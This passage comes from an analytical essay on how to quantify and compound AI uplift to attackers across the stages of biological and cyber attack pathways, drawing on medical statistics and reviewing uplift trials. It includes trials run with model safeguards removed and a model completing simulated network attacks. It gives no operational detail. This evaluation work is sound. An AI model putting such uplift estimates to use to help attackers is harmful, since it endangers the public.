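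So a pooled odds ratio understates what AI does for each person whenever the participants differ in skill. An analyst who applied the published 5.44 to the novices would get 38% instead of the true 50%. Two trials of the same AI system, with the same benefit to each person, would also produce different odds ratios if one recruited a more mixed group. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) treats this as a source of bias in meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. The usual method assumes that every trial gives an unbiased estimate of the same effect on comparable people, and few users state that assumption.

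### The dispute in medical statistics

Doctors face the same problem as the analyst of an attack pathway, because a trial measures a drug's effect in one population and their patient has a different baseline risk. The standard advice is to hold R, the relative risk, constant. According to Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, both the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for reviewers of medical evidence, and the widely used GRADE guidelines recommend combining the relative risk with the patient's own baseline risk. Statisticians have disagreed about this advice for decades.

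Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, wrote in 1958 that the decision was "whether we shall count the failures or the successes". She answered that it depends on what the intervention does. A polio vaccine acts on people who would otherwise catch polio, so its effect should be stated as a share of those people. Smoking kills people who would otherwise have lived, so its effect should be stated as a share of the would-be survivors. Provided that the vaccine never causes polio and smoking never saves a life, each share is the fraction of people who could have been affected who actually were. The percentage increase in deaths among smokers has no such meaning. By her rule, the gain at a stage of an attack should be stated as φ, since AI acts on people who would otherwise fail.

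Sheps argued from meaning and had little evidence about which measure stays constant. In *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis*, Deeks (2002) compared the measures across 551 systematic reviews. Risk ratios and odds ratios were more consistent from trial to trial than risk differences, and on average neither ratio was more consistent than the other. In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses, treatments meant to prevent a bad event gave the largest absolute benefit where the event was most common, as a constant risk ratio for that event would produce. Deeks also warned against choosing the scale that best fits one set of trials, because there are usually too few trials to tell which scale fits best.

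Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argue that medicine should stop using the relative risk, mainly because it depends on how common the outcome is as well as on how strong the effect is. In their hypothetical example, 77% of people with lung cancer smoke heavily and 58% of people without it do. The odds ratio is 2.42 however common cancer is, but the relative risk falls from 2.24 when 10% of people have cancer to 1.11 when 90% do. They also computed both measures for 140,620 trials from Cochrane reviews. The odds ratio was not associated with how common the outcome was, while the relative risk moved toward 1 as the outcome became more common. They recommend applying the odds ratio to the patient's baseline risk to calculate the absolute effect.

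The smoking example offers no evidence that the odds ratio stays constant when the baseline changes, because Doi and colleagues fixed the odds ratio when they fixed the two percentages at 77 and 58. Their table shows only how the relative risk behaves if the odds ratio is constant. The analysis of 140,620 trials is more relevant but still indirect, because it combines trials of thousands of different treatments. A lack of correlation across all of them doesn't show that any one treatment keeps its odds ratio when the baseline changes.

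In *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, the second of two replies by critics of the proposal, Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) directly made the charge of circularity. They also examined how odds ratios and risk ratios correlate with baseline risk in 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses, and concluded that the claim of portability is invalid. This is the better test because a meta-analysis collects trials of similar treatments.

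Doi and colleagues have a stronger argument, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* repeats. The same odds ratio can hold at every baseline, while the same risk ratio can't, because probabilities stop at 1. This is a good reason not to carry R = 2 to a 60% baseline. But it doesn't show that real treatments have a constant odds ratio, and Deeks found that no more common than a constant risk ratio. A later paper, *Likelihood ratio interpretation of the relative risk*, argues that the usual reading of the relative risk conflicts with Bayes' theorem. That objection may matter for clinical practice, but it doesn't affect the pathway calculation, which uses R only as one probability divided by another.

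*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from Sheps and adds a mechanism, missing from her argument, that would make her measure constant. In their model, each person either has or lacks a "switch" that determines whether the treatment works on them. For example, some people carry a gene that makes penicillin trigger an allergic reaction. If the gene is equally common in two populations and unrelated to other causes of allergic reactions, the survival ratio is the same in both, however different their baselines.

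Their practical example is a study of a COVID-19 vaccine in Israel, which reported a risk ratio of 3.2 for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. A doctor who applied that ratio to a patient with a 1% baseline risk would predict a 3.2% risk after vaccination. The survival ratio from the same study gives 1.0027%. Huitfeldt and colleagues think the second figure is far more realistic, arguing that about 0.0027% of people are susceptible to this reaction and that a patient's other heart risks don't change that. The failure ratio (here the survival ratio) gives the smaller answer because the result is applied to a higher baseline. When a trial result is applied to a harder stage, with a lower baseline, the failure ratio gives the larger answer.

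Huitfeldt and colleagues also argue against the odds ratio, building on the problem with pooling. Suppose two populations have the same mix of switches but different baselines. A measure that depended only on the switches would have the same value in each population and in the two combined. The odds ratio can't, unless the baselines are also equal or the treatment has no effect. In the earlier example, it was 9 in each population and 5.44 in the two combined. So nobody can defend a constant odds ratio by saying that people in both places respond to the treatment for the same reasons. Huitfeldt and colleagues warn against drawing very general conclusions from this, since θ might still be constant for some other reason, such as a uniform shift in skill.

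Huitfeldt traces Sheps's idea to W. S. Abbott, an entomologist who in 1925 wanted to measure how well insect sprays work. If 20% of insects die anyway and 40% die after spraying, then by Abbott's formula the spray killed 25% of those that would have lived, which is 1 − φ. Toxicologists, psychologists and philosophers later arrived at versions of the same measure. Huitfeldt takes this repeated rediscovery as a sign that the idea is sound, but it could equally have happened because the formula is simple.

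The evidence is less developed than the theory. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite Deeks to support the claim that the risk ratio is stable when a treatment reduces risk. For treatments that increase the chance of an event, they offer no test of the survival ratio but say that testing it should be a priority for future work.

Colnet and colleagues defend the absolute gain on different grounds. Carrying a risk difference to a new population requires adjusting only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect, whereas the other measures generally also require adjusting for everything that changes the baseline. But they add that for yes-or-no outcomes this works only for some baseline values, and in their Russian roulette model the risk difference depends on the baseline. They also give an example in which the ratio stayed the same across baselines. In data on blood-pressure drugs, the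 risk ratio for stroke was 0.6 both for people with a baseline risk of 20% and for people with a baseline risk of 1.5%, while the number of people a doctor had to treat to prevent one stroke was 13 in the first group and 167 in the second.

### Which scale suits a stage of an attack

Medical evidence doesn't transfer directly to AI uplift. The interventions in Deeks's samples mostly prevented something, and if we describe AI as preventing failure, the constant risk ratio for bad events is a constant φ. But a preventive drug typically blocks one cause of one disease, while a person attempting a hard stage can fail for many reasons, and AI may fix only some of them.

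Huitfeldt and colleagues recognise this limit in their own field. They don't extend the argument for a constant ratio of deaths to cover deaths from all causes, because no treatment prevents every way of dying. In the tranexamic acid trial, deaths from bleeding fell by about a seventh, from 5.7% to 4.9%, while deaths from all causes fell by about a tenth, from 16.0% to 14.5%. Passing a stage is like surviving every cause of death, and an AI system that fixes one problem leaves the others in place. The share of failures it turns into successes will then be lower wherever people have more problems, so a constant φ will overstate the gain at a harder stage.

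Huitfeldt and colleagues' reason for rejecting a constant R when an intervention raises risk is also weaker here. For R to be constant, some people must be unable to experience the event unless they get the treatment. In the penicillin example, this would require a gene that prevents all allergic reactions to anything in people who avoid penicillin. They reasonably call that unrealistic, and add that evolution would have spread such a gene to everyone long ago. Neither point applies to a task that requires several things to go right. Somebody who lacks one necessary piece of knowledge fails however well they do everything else, so the obstacle story applies and R is constant.

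The choice of measure should therefore depend on what the AI does at the stage, not on a general rule. If the AI supplies one missing piece among several, R is the natural measure to carry. If it makes people somewhat better at everything, θ is. If it can do the whole task by itself, the person's own skill matters less. Suppose the AI alone succeeds with probability 0.25, independently of the person. The stage then fails only if both fail, so p′ = 1 − 0.75(1 − p), which is the formula for a constant φ of 0.75. This could describe planning, where a system might write an adequate plan unaided. It is much less plausible for production, as long as a person has to do the physical work.

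Testing the same system at two baselines, for instance with more and less skilled people, could help to decide between the scales. If the first group goes from 20% to 40% and the second has a baseline of 5%, the four formulas predict 10% (constant R), 12.3% (constant θ), 25% (constant δ) and 28.8% (constant φ) for the second group. Among 50 people in the second group with AI, that is about 5, 6, 12 or 14 successes. If researchers already knew the 5% baseline well, a group of this size would usually be enough to distinguish a constant R from a constant φ, but far too small to distinguish a constant R from a constant θ. The second distinction matters less at low baselines. If the trial ratio was 2 and the odds ratio 2.67, both assumptions give a ratio between 2 and 2.67 for a harder stage.

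Until somebody runs such a test, an analyst can calculate the answer on all four scales and report the range. The range is narrow near the trial's own baseline. At a baseline of 15%, for example, the four formulas give between 30% and 36%, but at 1% they give between 2% and 26%. A trial can't easily narrow that range by recruiting people with a 1% baseline, because with 100 such people in the comparison group, there is a 37% chance that none of them succeeds, which would leave R and θ undefined.

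## Modest gains at several stages

A chatbot that helps an attacker plan will probably help a little with the other stages too. When several stage probabilities change at once, the pathway probability changes by the product of all the stage ratios:

P′/P = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

If each of five stages becomes 1.2 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49 times as likely to succeed. A ratio of 1.4 at each stage gives 5.38. The ratio needed at each stage is the fifth root of the overall ratio, so doubling the overall chance of success takes about 1.15 at each stage, and a fivefold rise takes 1.38.

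In the four-stage example, a ratio of 1.2 at every stage raises planning from 0.5 to 0.6, acquisition from 0.4 to 0.48, production from 0.1 to 0.12 and delivery from 0.2 to 0.24. This raises P from 0.004 to 0.0083. The two-point gain at production would alarm few people and would be hard to detect in a trial. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, telling 12% from 10% takes about 3,800 people in each group. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. Trials of that size could easily find no significant effect at any stage even if the attacker's overall chance had doubled.

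### How many stages?

A claim of "1.2× per stage" has no definite meaning until one knows how many stages there are.

| Stages | P′/P if every R is 1.2 | P′/P if every R is 1.4 | R per stage that doubles P | R per stage that gives 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.07 | 3.84 | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 5.38 | 1.15 | 1.38 |
| 7 | 3.58 | 10.5 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 837 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

If an analyst splits each of five stages into four sub-stages and assigns a ratio of 1.2 to all twenty, the calculated overall uplift rises from a factor of 2.49 to 38, though nothing about the attacker or the AI system has changed. For the two results to agree, the four sub-stage ratios within each stage must multiply to 1.2, so their geometric mean must be 1.047 (the fourth root of 1.2).

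The sub-stage ratios don't have to be equal. If AI doubles the chance of passing production from 0.1 to 0.2, and production consists of two sub-stages with baselines of 0.25 and 0.4, the gain could come entirely from the first (0.25 to 0.5) or equally from both (a ratio of 1.41 each). Both give the same P. The danger is that experts asked about narrow steps may answer "about 1.2" for each one out of habit. Asking the same experts for a whole-stage ratio would expose the inconsistency.

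Errors in the stage probabilities compound in the same way, which may explain a discrepancy that Anterola and colleagues report. In their illustrative model of an attack on a company's network, eight phase probabilities multiply to 0.084. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated attack of this kind in 6 of 10 runs. The researchers treat both figures as estimates of the same completion rate and note that they differ about sevenfold, but leave the discrepancy unresolved.

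One of the eight phases has a probability of 1, and the other seven range from 0.5 to 0.9. Their product is about 0.08, the same as if each of the seven were 0.70. To match the test's completion rate of 0.60, each would need to be about 0.93. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% interval for 6 completions in 10 runs is about 0.26 to 0.88. Differences between the tasks might explain some of it, because the phase values come from a ransomware scenario, while the test has a fixed way in and ends with control of the network.

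### Odds ratios along a pathway

Multiplying the probability ratios for each stage gives the ratio for the whole pathway, but multiplying the odds ratios does not. Suppose AI triples the odds of success at every stage of the example (θ = 3).

| Stage | Baseline p | p with AI | Probability ratio (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Acquisition | 0.4 | 0.667 | 1.67 |
| Production | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
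| Delivery | 0.2 | 0.429 | 2.14 |
| Whole pathway | 0.004 | 0.054 | 13.4 |

Multiplying the odds ratios instead gives 3⁴ = 81, which is six times too high. The mistake is easy to miss because 81 × 0.004 = 0.324 is still a valid probability.

Dividing the earlier formula p′ = θp/(1 − p + θp) by p gives

R = θ / (1 + (θ − 1)p),

a conversion that *A review of risk concepts and models* describes as often used in medicine. The denominator is the factor by which θ overstates R. At the four stages it is 2, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.4, and these multiply to the sixfold error. The overstatement is negligible when success is rare and grows with p until, near certainty, R is close to 1 however large θ is. Diaz-Quijano (2012), in *A simple method for estimating relative risk using logistic regression*, found the same pattern when he ran regressions on outcomes of different frequencies, with odds ratios overstating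 relative risks more and more as the outcome became commoner.

*Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* gives epidemiologists' rule of thumb that the odds ratio adequately approximates the risk ratio when the outcome occurs in 10% of people or fewer. That may be good enough for one outcome, but it is too loose for a pathway, because the errors multiply across stages. With an odds ratio θ of 3 and a baseline probability p of 10%, the probability ratio R is 2.5, so the odds ratio overstates it by 20%. Over four such stages, the odds ratios multiply to 81 and the probability ratios to 39, an overstatement by a factor of about two. The error also grows with θ, so an odds ratio of 10 at the same baseline corresponds to a probability ratio of only 5.3. A better test is whether (θ − 1)p, added up over all the stages, is well below 1.

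The rarity of a completed attack also doesn't justify multiplying the stages' odds ratios as if they were probability ratios. In the example, the odds ratio for the whole pathway is 14.1, close to the probability ratio of 13.4, because both values of P are small. But the approximation has to hold at each stage, and success at the individual stages is not rare.

Published odds ratios often come from a logistic regression that adjusts for participants' characteristics. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* cautions that converting an adjusted odds ratio with the formula above gives a ratio too far from 1 when outcomes are common and baselines vary between people. In the pooling example, the odds ratio was 9 for both novices and practised people, and the average baseline was 30%. The formula gives R = 9/3.4 = 2.65, but the true ratio for the whole group was 2.33. The overstatement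 is 13% at one stage and would be 66% over four such stages.

Sociologists have studied the same relationship between steps and outcomes in schooling, where a pupil has to finish one level before starting the next. Buis (2017), in *Not All Transitions Are Equal*, shows that the effect of a variable on the final outcome is a weighted sum of its effects on the log odds of passing each step. The weight of a step is the product of three quantities:

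- the share of people who reach the step;
- p(1 − p), which is largest when half of them pass;
- the amount by which passing the step raises the expected final outcome.

If an attack counts only when it is complete, completion has the value 1 and any other outcome has the value 0. Buis suggests the same coding for studies of military service in which the only outcome of interest is exposure to combat. The expected outcome is then zero after failing a stage and the product of the later stage probabilities after passing it. Multiplying the three quantities gives P(1 − p) for each stage, so a small gain at one stage adds about (1 − p) × ln θ to the logarithm of P.

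In the example, 1 − p is 0.5 for planning, 0.6 for acquisition, 0.9 for production and 0.8 for delivery, so the same small odds ratio contributes almost twice as much at production as at planning. With θ = 1.1 at every stage, this shortcut gives a 1.31× rise in P. The exact figure is 1.30×, while multiplying the four odds ratios together gives 1.46×. The shortcut overestimates the effect of large gains because 1 − p shrinks as p rises. With θ = 3 it gives 21.7× instead of 13.4×, so for gains of that size an analyst has to convert each stage separately.

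### When separately measured ratios do not compound

Like the stage probabilities, the stage ratios have to be conditional. Each ratio has to compare the people in the AI group who passed the earlier stages with the people in the comparison group who did. If trials test each stage on new volunteers, multiplying their ratios can give the wrong overall ratio even if every trial is accurate.

In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers, half are practised and half are novices. AI raises the novices' chance of passing the planning stage from 0.2 to 0.8, while the practised attackers' chance stays at 0.8. At the production stage, AI multiplies both groups' chances by 1.5, from 0.4 to 0.6 for practised attackers and from 0.1 to 0.15 for novices.

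Without AI, 40 practised attackers and 10 novices reach production, and 16 of the practised attackers and 1 novice pass it, for a total of 17. With AI, 40 of each group reach production, and 24 practised attackers and 6 novices pass, for a total of 30. AI therefore multiplies the number who pass both stages by 30/17 = 1.76. Testing each stage on a fresh mixed group would give ratios of 1.6 for planning and 1.5 for production, which multiply to 2.4.

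The filtered ratio at production is only 1.10, because the pass rate among attackers who reach that stage rises from 34% to 37.5%. Multiplying 1.6 by 1.10 gives the right answer. Buis discusses the equivalent problem in education, which the economists Cameron and Heckman raised in 1998. Children from poorer families who reach the later levels tend to be unusually able, so comparing children at those levels understates the effect of family background. Likewise, the unaided attackers who reach production are mostly practised, so the filtered ratio understates how much AI helps each person there, though it is still the correct ratio for calculating P.

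Multiplying the ratios from separate trials can also understate the overall gain. Suppose AI doubles the practised attackers' chances at both stages, from 0.4 to 0.8, and does nothing for novices, whose chances are 0.2 at planning and 0.1 at production. The separate trials give 1.67 × 1.8 = 3, but the true ratio is 33/9 = 3.67, because the people whom AI gets through planning are the same people it helps most at production. Whether separate ratios overstate or understate the result therefore depends largely on whether AI helps weak attackers or strong ones. A trial can help show which by reporting results separately for people with different levels of skill.

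### Ceilings and harmful advice

Compounding weakens as stages reach a probability of 1. Suppose that each new AI model multiplied every stage probability in the example by 1.2 until that probability reached 1. Each of the first three models would multiply P by 2.07. Planning would reach 1 with the fourth model, so the fifth would multiply P by only 1.73. Acquisition would reach 1 with the sixth model, delivery with the ninth and production with the thirteenth, reducing the multiplier for later models to 1.44, then 1.2 and finally 1. Extrapolating from the first three models would badly overestimate the effect of later ones.

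Phases reach the limit of 1 much sooner in the eight-phase network attack described by Anterola and colleagues, because several already have probabilities between 0.8 and 1. A ratio of 1.4 at every phase would multiply P by 14.8 and give an impossible pathway probability of 1.23. Capping each phase at 1 reduces the overall ratio to 6.3 and P to 0.52. Ignoring phases near their ceilings altogether would also be a mistake. Four steps with baselines of 85% could together raise P by a factor of up to 1.9, and SaferAI's modellers stop asking experts for estimates at 85%.

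Strong attackers have the least room for relative improvement because the probability of passing a stage cannot exceed 1. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and similarly equipped groups may receive less relative uplift because their baseline capabilities are already high, although modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms. For example, an attacker who passes each of four stages with probability 0.9 has a P of 0.656, which can rise by a factor of 1.52 at most. An attacker with probability 0.2 at each stage goes from 0.0016 to 0.0061 if AI multiplies each stage's probability by 1.4, a factor of 3.84. But the first attacker could gain up to 34 percentage points, while the second gains less than half a point.

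Stage ratios can also be below 1, since confident but wrong advice can waste an attacker's time and materials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Losses compound across stages as gains do, so a ratio of 0.9 at each of five stages cuts P by 41%. Losses at some stages can also cancel gains at others. With ratios of 1.2 at planning and acquisition and 0.7 at production, P hardly changes (1.2 × 1.2 × 0.7 = 1.008). A single stage can lower P all the way to zero, whereas a ceiling limits how far it can raise P.

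In two of the scenarios modeled in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, espionage by a top-level state team and ransomware against a large company, the AI systems of late 2025 lower the expected harm. The estimates came from simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as cybersecurity specialists would. The reasons in their answers were that the tools would create friction and could mislead attackers. Small reductions in several terms of the formula multiplied into a large reduction overall.

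Part of that reduction is probably an artefact. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges for the AI case than the baseline ranges they had been shown, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the modellers calculate the average as (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the bounds. With a best guess of 10, baseline bounds of 5 and 65 give an average of 18.3, while AI-case bounds of 5 and 15 give an average of 10. The ratio of the AI average to the baseline average would be 0.55, although nobody had suggested that AI reduces the quantity.

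### Joint gains exceed the sum of separate gains

Ratios multiply, so the absolute gains they produce do not add up. Doubling production alone raises P from 0.004 to 0.008, a gain of 0.004, and doubling delivery alone gives the same gain. Doubling both raises P to 0.016, a gain of 0.012, which is 0.004 more than the two separate gains together. The extra successes come from attackers who needed help at both stages. For any two stages the excess is

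P × (R₁ − 1) × (R₂ − 1).

If both ratios are above 1, the excess is positive, and it grows with the number of stages improved. Doubling all four stage probabilities raises P by 0.060, whereas the four separate gains add up to 0.016. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below, the excess is negative. If both are below 1, the excess is positive again, so the joint loss is smaller than the two separate losses combined. Halving both production and delivery lowers P by 0.003, whereas halving either one alone lowers it by 0.002.

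An evaluator who tests a model one stage at a time and adds up how much each gain alone would raise P will therefore underestimate its total effect if it helps at several stages. Multiplying the ratios avoids this, though the selection problem above still applies.

### Which stage gets the credit

The share of the joint gain of 0.012 credited to production depends on which stage's help an analyst adds first. If the analyst starts with production, production gets 0.004 and delivery gets the remaining 0.008. In the other order, production gets 0.008. Both splits are arithmetically correct, and neither order is more natural, because the AI system supplies both kinds of help at once. The order in which the attacker meets the stages doesn't settle the choice either, since it doesn't affect the product of the stage probabilities.

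The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging a stage's contribution over every possible order. Production and delivery then get 0.006 each. When the gains are unequal, the stage that AI helps more gets a larger share. For example, if AI triples the chance of success at production and multiplies the chance at planning by 1.2, P rises by 0.0104. Production contributes 0.008 if it is counted first and 0.0096 if it is counted second, so it gets the average, 0.0088, or 85% of the gain. Planning gets the other 15%.

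*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to the logarithm of the total risk. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each stage adds ln R regardless of order, and no averaging is needed. In the last example, ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 1.2 = 0.18, so the shares are 86% for production and 14% for planning. In the earlier table, where the odds ratio was 3 at every stage, the shares are 16% for planning, 20% for acquisition, 35% for production and 29% for delivery.

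Neither version depends on order, but logarithmic shares also don't depend on how finely the analyst divides the pathway. If AI quadruples both production and delivery, P rises from 0.004 to 0.064, and both versions give each stage half the credit. If the analyst then splits production into two sub-stages, each with a ratio of 2, delivery's logarithmic share is still a half, but its average contribution to P falls from 0.030 to 0.028 because there are more orders to average over.

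These percentages don't show the size of the gain, since two ratios of 1.01 split the credit evenly, just as two ratios of 4 do. They also need care when some ratios are below 1. SaferAI's modellers divide each logarithm by the sum of the logarithms' absolute values, so ratios of 2, 2 and 0.5 get shares of +33%, +33% and −33%. Each doubling gets only a third, although the net gain is itself a doubling.

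Using these shares, the modellers found that no single term (attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success or harm per success) drove the increase in risk across their nine scenarios, and that attempts per attacker was never the largest. Results for the steps of an attack were also mixed. Entry to the target's network was among the most important steps in many scenarios but had a negative share in others. The modellers describe the numbers as illustrative, and the inputs came from the same simulated experts whose narrow ranges produced some of the negative values.

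A developer deciding whether to block a model's help at one stage needs a different number, the drop in P if that help is removed while the rest remains. This drop equals P′ × (1 − 1/R). If AI doubles the chance of success at both production and delivery, blocking its help at either stage lowers P from 0.016 to 0.008. That prevents two-thirds of the total gain of 0.012, and the shares for the two stages add up to 133% because the stage probabilities multiply. For the same reason, a trial of a model that helps only at production would suggest that blocking this help prevents a gain of 0.004, but it prevents twice that when the model also helps at delivery.

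## What uplift trials measured and whether it can be multiplied

The uplift ratio for a stage can be multiplied with the ratios for other stages only if it compares the probabilities of passing that stage with and without AI, and many published trials don't provide such a ratio. Some researchers measure the share of people who complete a task, which is a probability, but others grade written plans or answers, and an average grade is not a probability of passing. The largest trial that counted completed tasks found small and uncertain gains, while the best-known large gains come mostly from grades and test questions.

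### The largest laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 novices to work with AI and 76 to work with only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The AI group then had access to mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted a warm-up task, three core tasks and a measurement task. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had submitted them.

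The counts below follow from the published percentages, differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Absolute gain | Probability ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | +4.2 points | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Core task 1 | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | +13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Core task 2 | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | −2.8 points | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
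| Core task 3 | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | +6.3 points | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | +3.8 points | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | −1.4 points | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row is the main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance. None of the differences is statistically significant. Core task 1 came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group finished it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of AI users and 62.5% of the others passed core task 1, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But this was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of tests.

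After seeing how few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. They describe this as a modest benefit.

### Whether the gains compounded

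Ratios of 1.4 at five independent tasks multiply to 5.4, but the uncertainty compounds too. Raising both ends of the interval to the fifth power gives a range from 0.2 to 123, so the combined effect could be anything from a large hindrance to a very large benefit.

That range assumes that the ratio is the same unknown number at every task. If the errors at the five tasks were unrelated, some would cancel out, and the range would be roughly 1.3 to 22. The right range is somewhere between these two, because part of the uncertainty is about AI's average effect and part is about how much the effect varies from task to task.

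The measured ratio for completing the sequence was 0.79, below these figures. This is weaker evidence against compounding than it appears, because the main outcome required three tasks rather than five. Three ratios of 1.4 multiply to 2.74, just above the top of the measured interval (2.62). The ratios observed at the three core tasks multiply to only 1.62, well inside the interval. The trial is therefore some evidence against a ratio of 2.7 and almost none against 1.6.

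The pooled model gives a third figure, 1.32, for completing the core tasks (interval 0.69 to 2.35). This is lower than the uplift for a typical task multiplied across all three, probably because the model allows for differences in skill, and the strong participants who complete all three tasks have less room to improve.

Conditional rates, again multiplied in the order 1, 3, 2, show where the measured ratio came from.

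| Stage | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed core task 1 | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 1.25 |
| Of those, passed core task 3 | 9 of 42 | 14 of 53 | 1.23 |
| Of those, passed core task 2 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 14 | 0.51 |
| All three | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | 0.79 |

The AI group's gains on core tasks 1 and 3 compounded, making it 1.54 times as likely as the internet group to pass both. Its lower pass rate on core task 2 cancelled that gain. If the 14 AI users who passed both had then passed core task 2 at the internet group's rate of 56%, about 8 would have finished instead of 4, and the overall ratio would have been about 1.5.

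The gap between 4 of 14 and 5 of 9 is weak evidence of a real difference, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 38% of the time. Two other explanations are also plausible. AI may have helped weaker participants through core tasks 1 and 3 who then lacked the skill for core task 2, which is the selection effect described in the last section. Or AI may have given bad advice on core task 2. Only bad advice could reduce the chances of an attacker who would have succeeded without AI.

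### Progress at single steps

Hong and colleagues also split the core and measurement tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of core task 2.

The researchers had also defined a milestone partway through each task. In three tasks, nobody could succeed without meeting the milestone's criteria, so the task ratio is exactly the ratio for reaching the milestone multiplied by the ratio for finishing from there.

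| Task | Reached the milestone, internet only | Reached the milestone, with AI | Ratio for reaching it | Ratio for finishing afterwards | Ratio for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core task 1 | 49 of 76 | 58 of 77 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Core task 2 | 18 of 76 | 22 of 77 | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Measurement | 7 of 76 | 14 of 77 | 1.97 | 0.80 | 1.58 |

AI users were more likely to reach the milestone in all three tasks, but in two of them they were then less likely to finish. Using the milestone ratio for the whole of core task 2 would give 1.21, but the actual ratio was 0.85.

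Transcripts from core task 2 partly support the bad-advice explanation, since the models often gave wrong designs and recommended the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Selection could still account for part of the drop, because the 22 AI users who reached the milestone probably included some who would not have reached it without AI.

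Core task 3 also had a milestone, but it can't be used in this way because people could pass the task without meeting it. In the AI group, 14 people passed the task and only 10 met the milestone, which measured something different from the final test. The milestone is therefore not a stage, and its ratio (0.99) does not belong in the product.

A second statistical model estimated how much AI raises the odds of getting further in each task. It gives an 81% to 96% probability that AI helps, depending on the task. This is the strongest sign of uplift in the trial, but the model's odds ratios can't replace stage ratios because it assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step of a task. It therefore averages the early gains in core task 2 with the loss at the end.

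The trial also lasted only eight weeks. AI users who were further along by the end might have finished with more time, which an attacker may have. Hong and colleagues mention this possibility and warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and users were both likely to improve.

The trial doesn't show whether AI helps weak or strong participants more, which determines whether multiplying separately measured ratios overstates the total gain. At core task 1, the odds ratio for AI was about a third lower for each additional standard deviation of biology experience. That would suggest AI helps less experienced people more, but the interval for the change runs from a 66% fall to a 36% rise. The researchers did not run this analysis for the harder tasks because too few people passed them.

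### A pilot that reported conditional rates

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports the kind of data that a pathway calculation needs, but for only ten people. They worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States but had no laboratory experience. Five used the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. The procedure took three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before.

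On the first attempt, 4 of the 5 people without AI passed day one, 1 of those 4 passed day two, and that person passed day three. With AI, all 5 people passed day one, 3 of them passed day two, and all 3 passed day three. Each day's pass rate counts only people who passed the previous day, so the ratios between the two groups' daily rates multiply to exactly the ratio between their overall success rates of 60% and 20% (1.25 × 2.4 × 1 = 3).

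With groups of five, however, a gap this large or larger would occur by chance about half the time. Experts also gave brief help to participants who got stuck, so the rates don't describe people working alone. After a second attempt, the paper reports success rates of 60% without AI and 80% with it, a ratio of 1.33. (The counts in its text add up to 40% for the group without AI, which would make the ratio 2.)

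The paper recommends that future trials let people attempt every part of a procedure, even if they failed an earlier part. This would show where people get stuck and provide more data on the later parts. But the pass rates for later parts would then include people who had failed earlier ones, unless researchers separately report results for those who had passed every earlier part.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic procedures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift and surprisingly good performance by everyone, including the people without AI. With baselines that high, no AI system could have shown a large uplift ratio. Anthropic concluded that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people think, which affects the baseline chance of success even though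 the trial measured no gain.

### Anthropic's trials of written plans

Anthropic's larger trials tested planning. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven AI developers, which was this trial by Anthropic.

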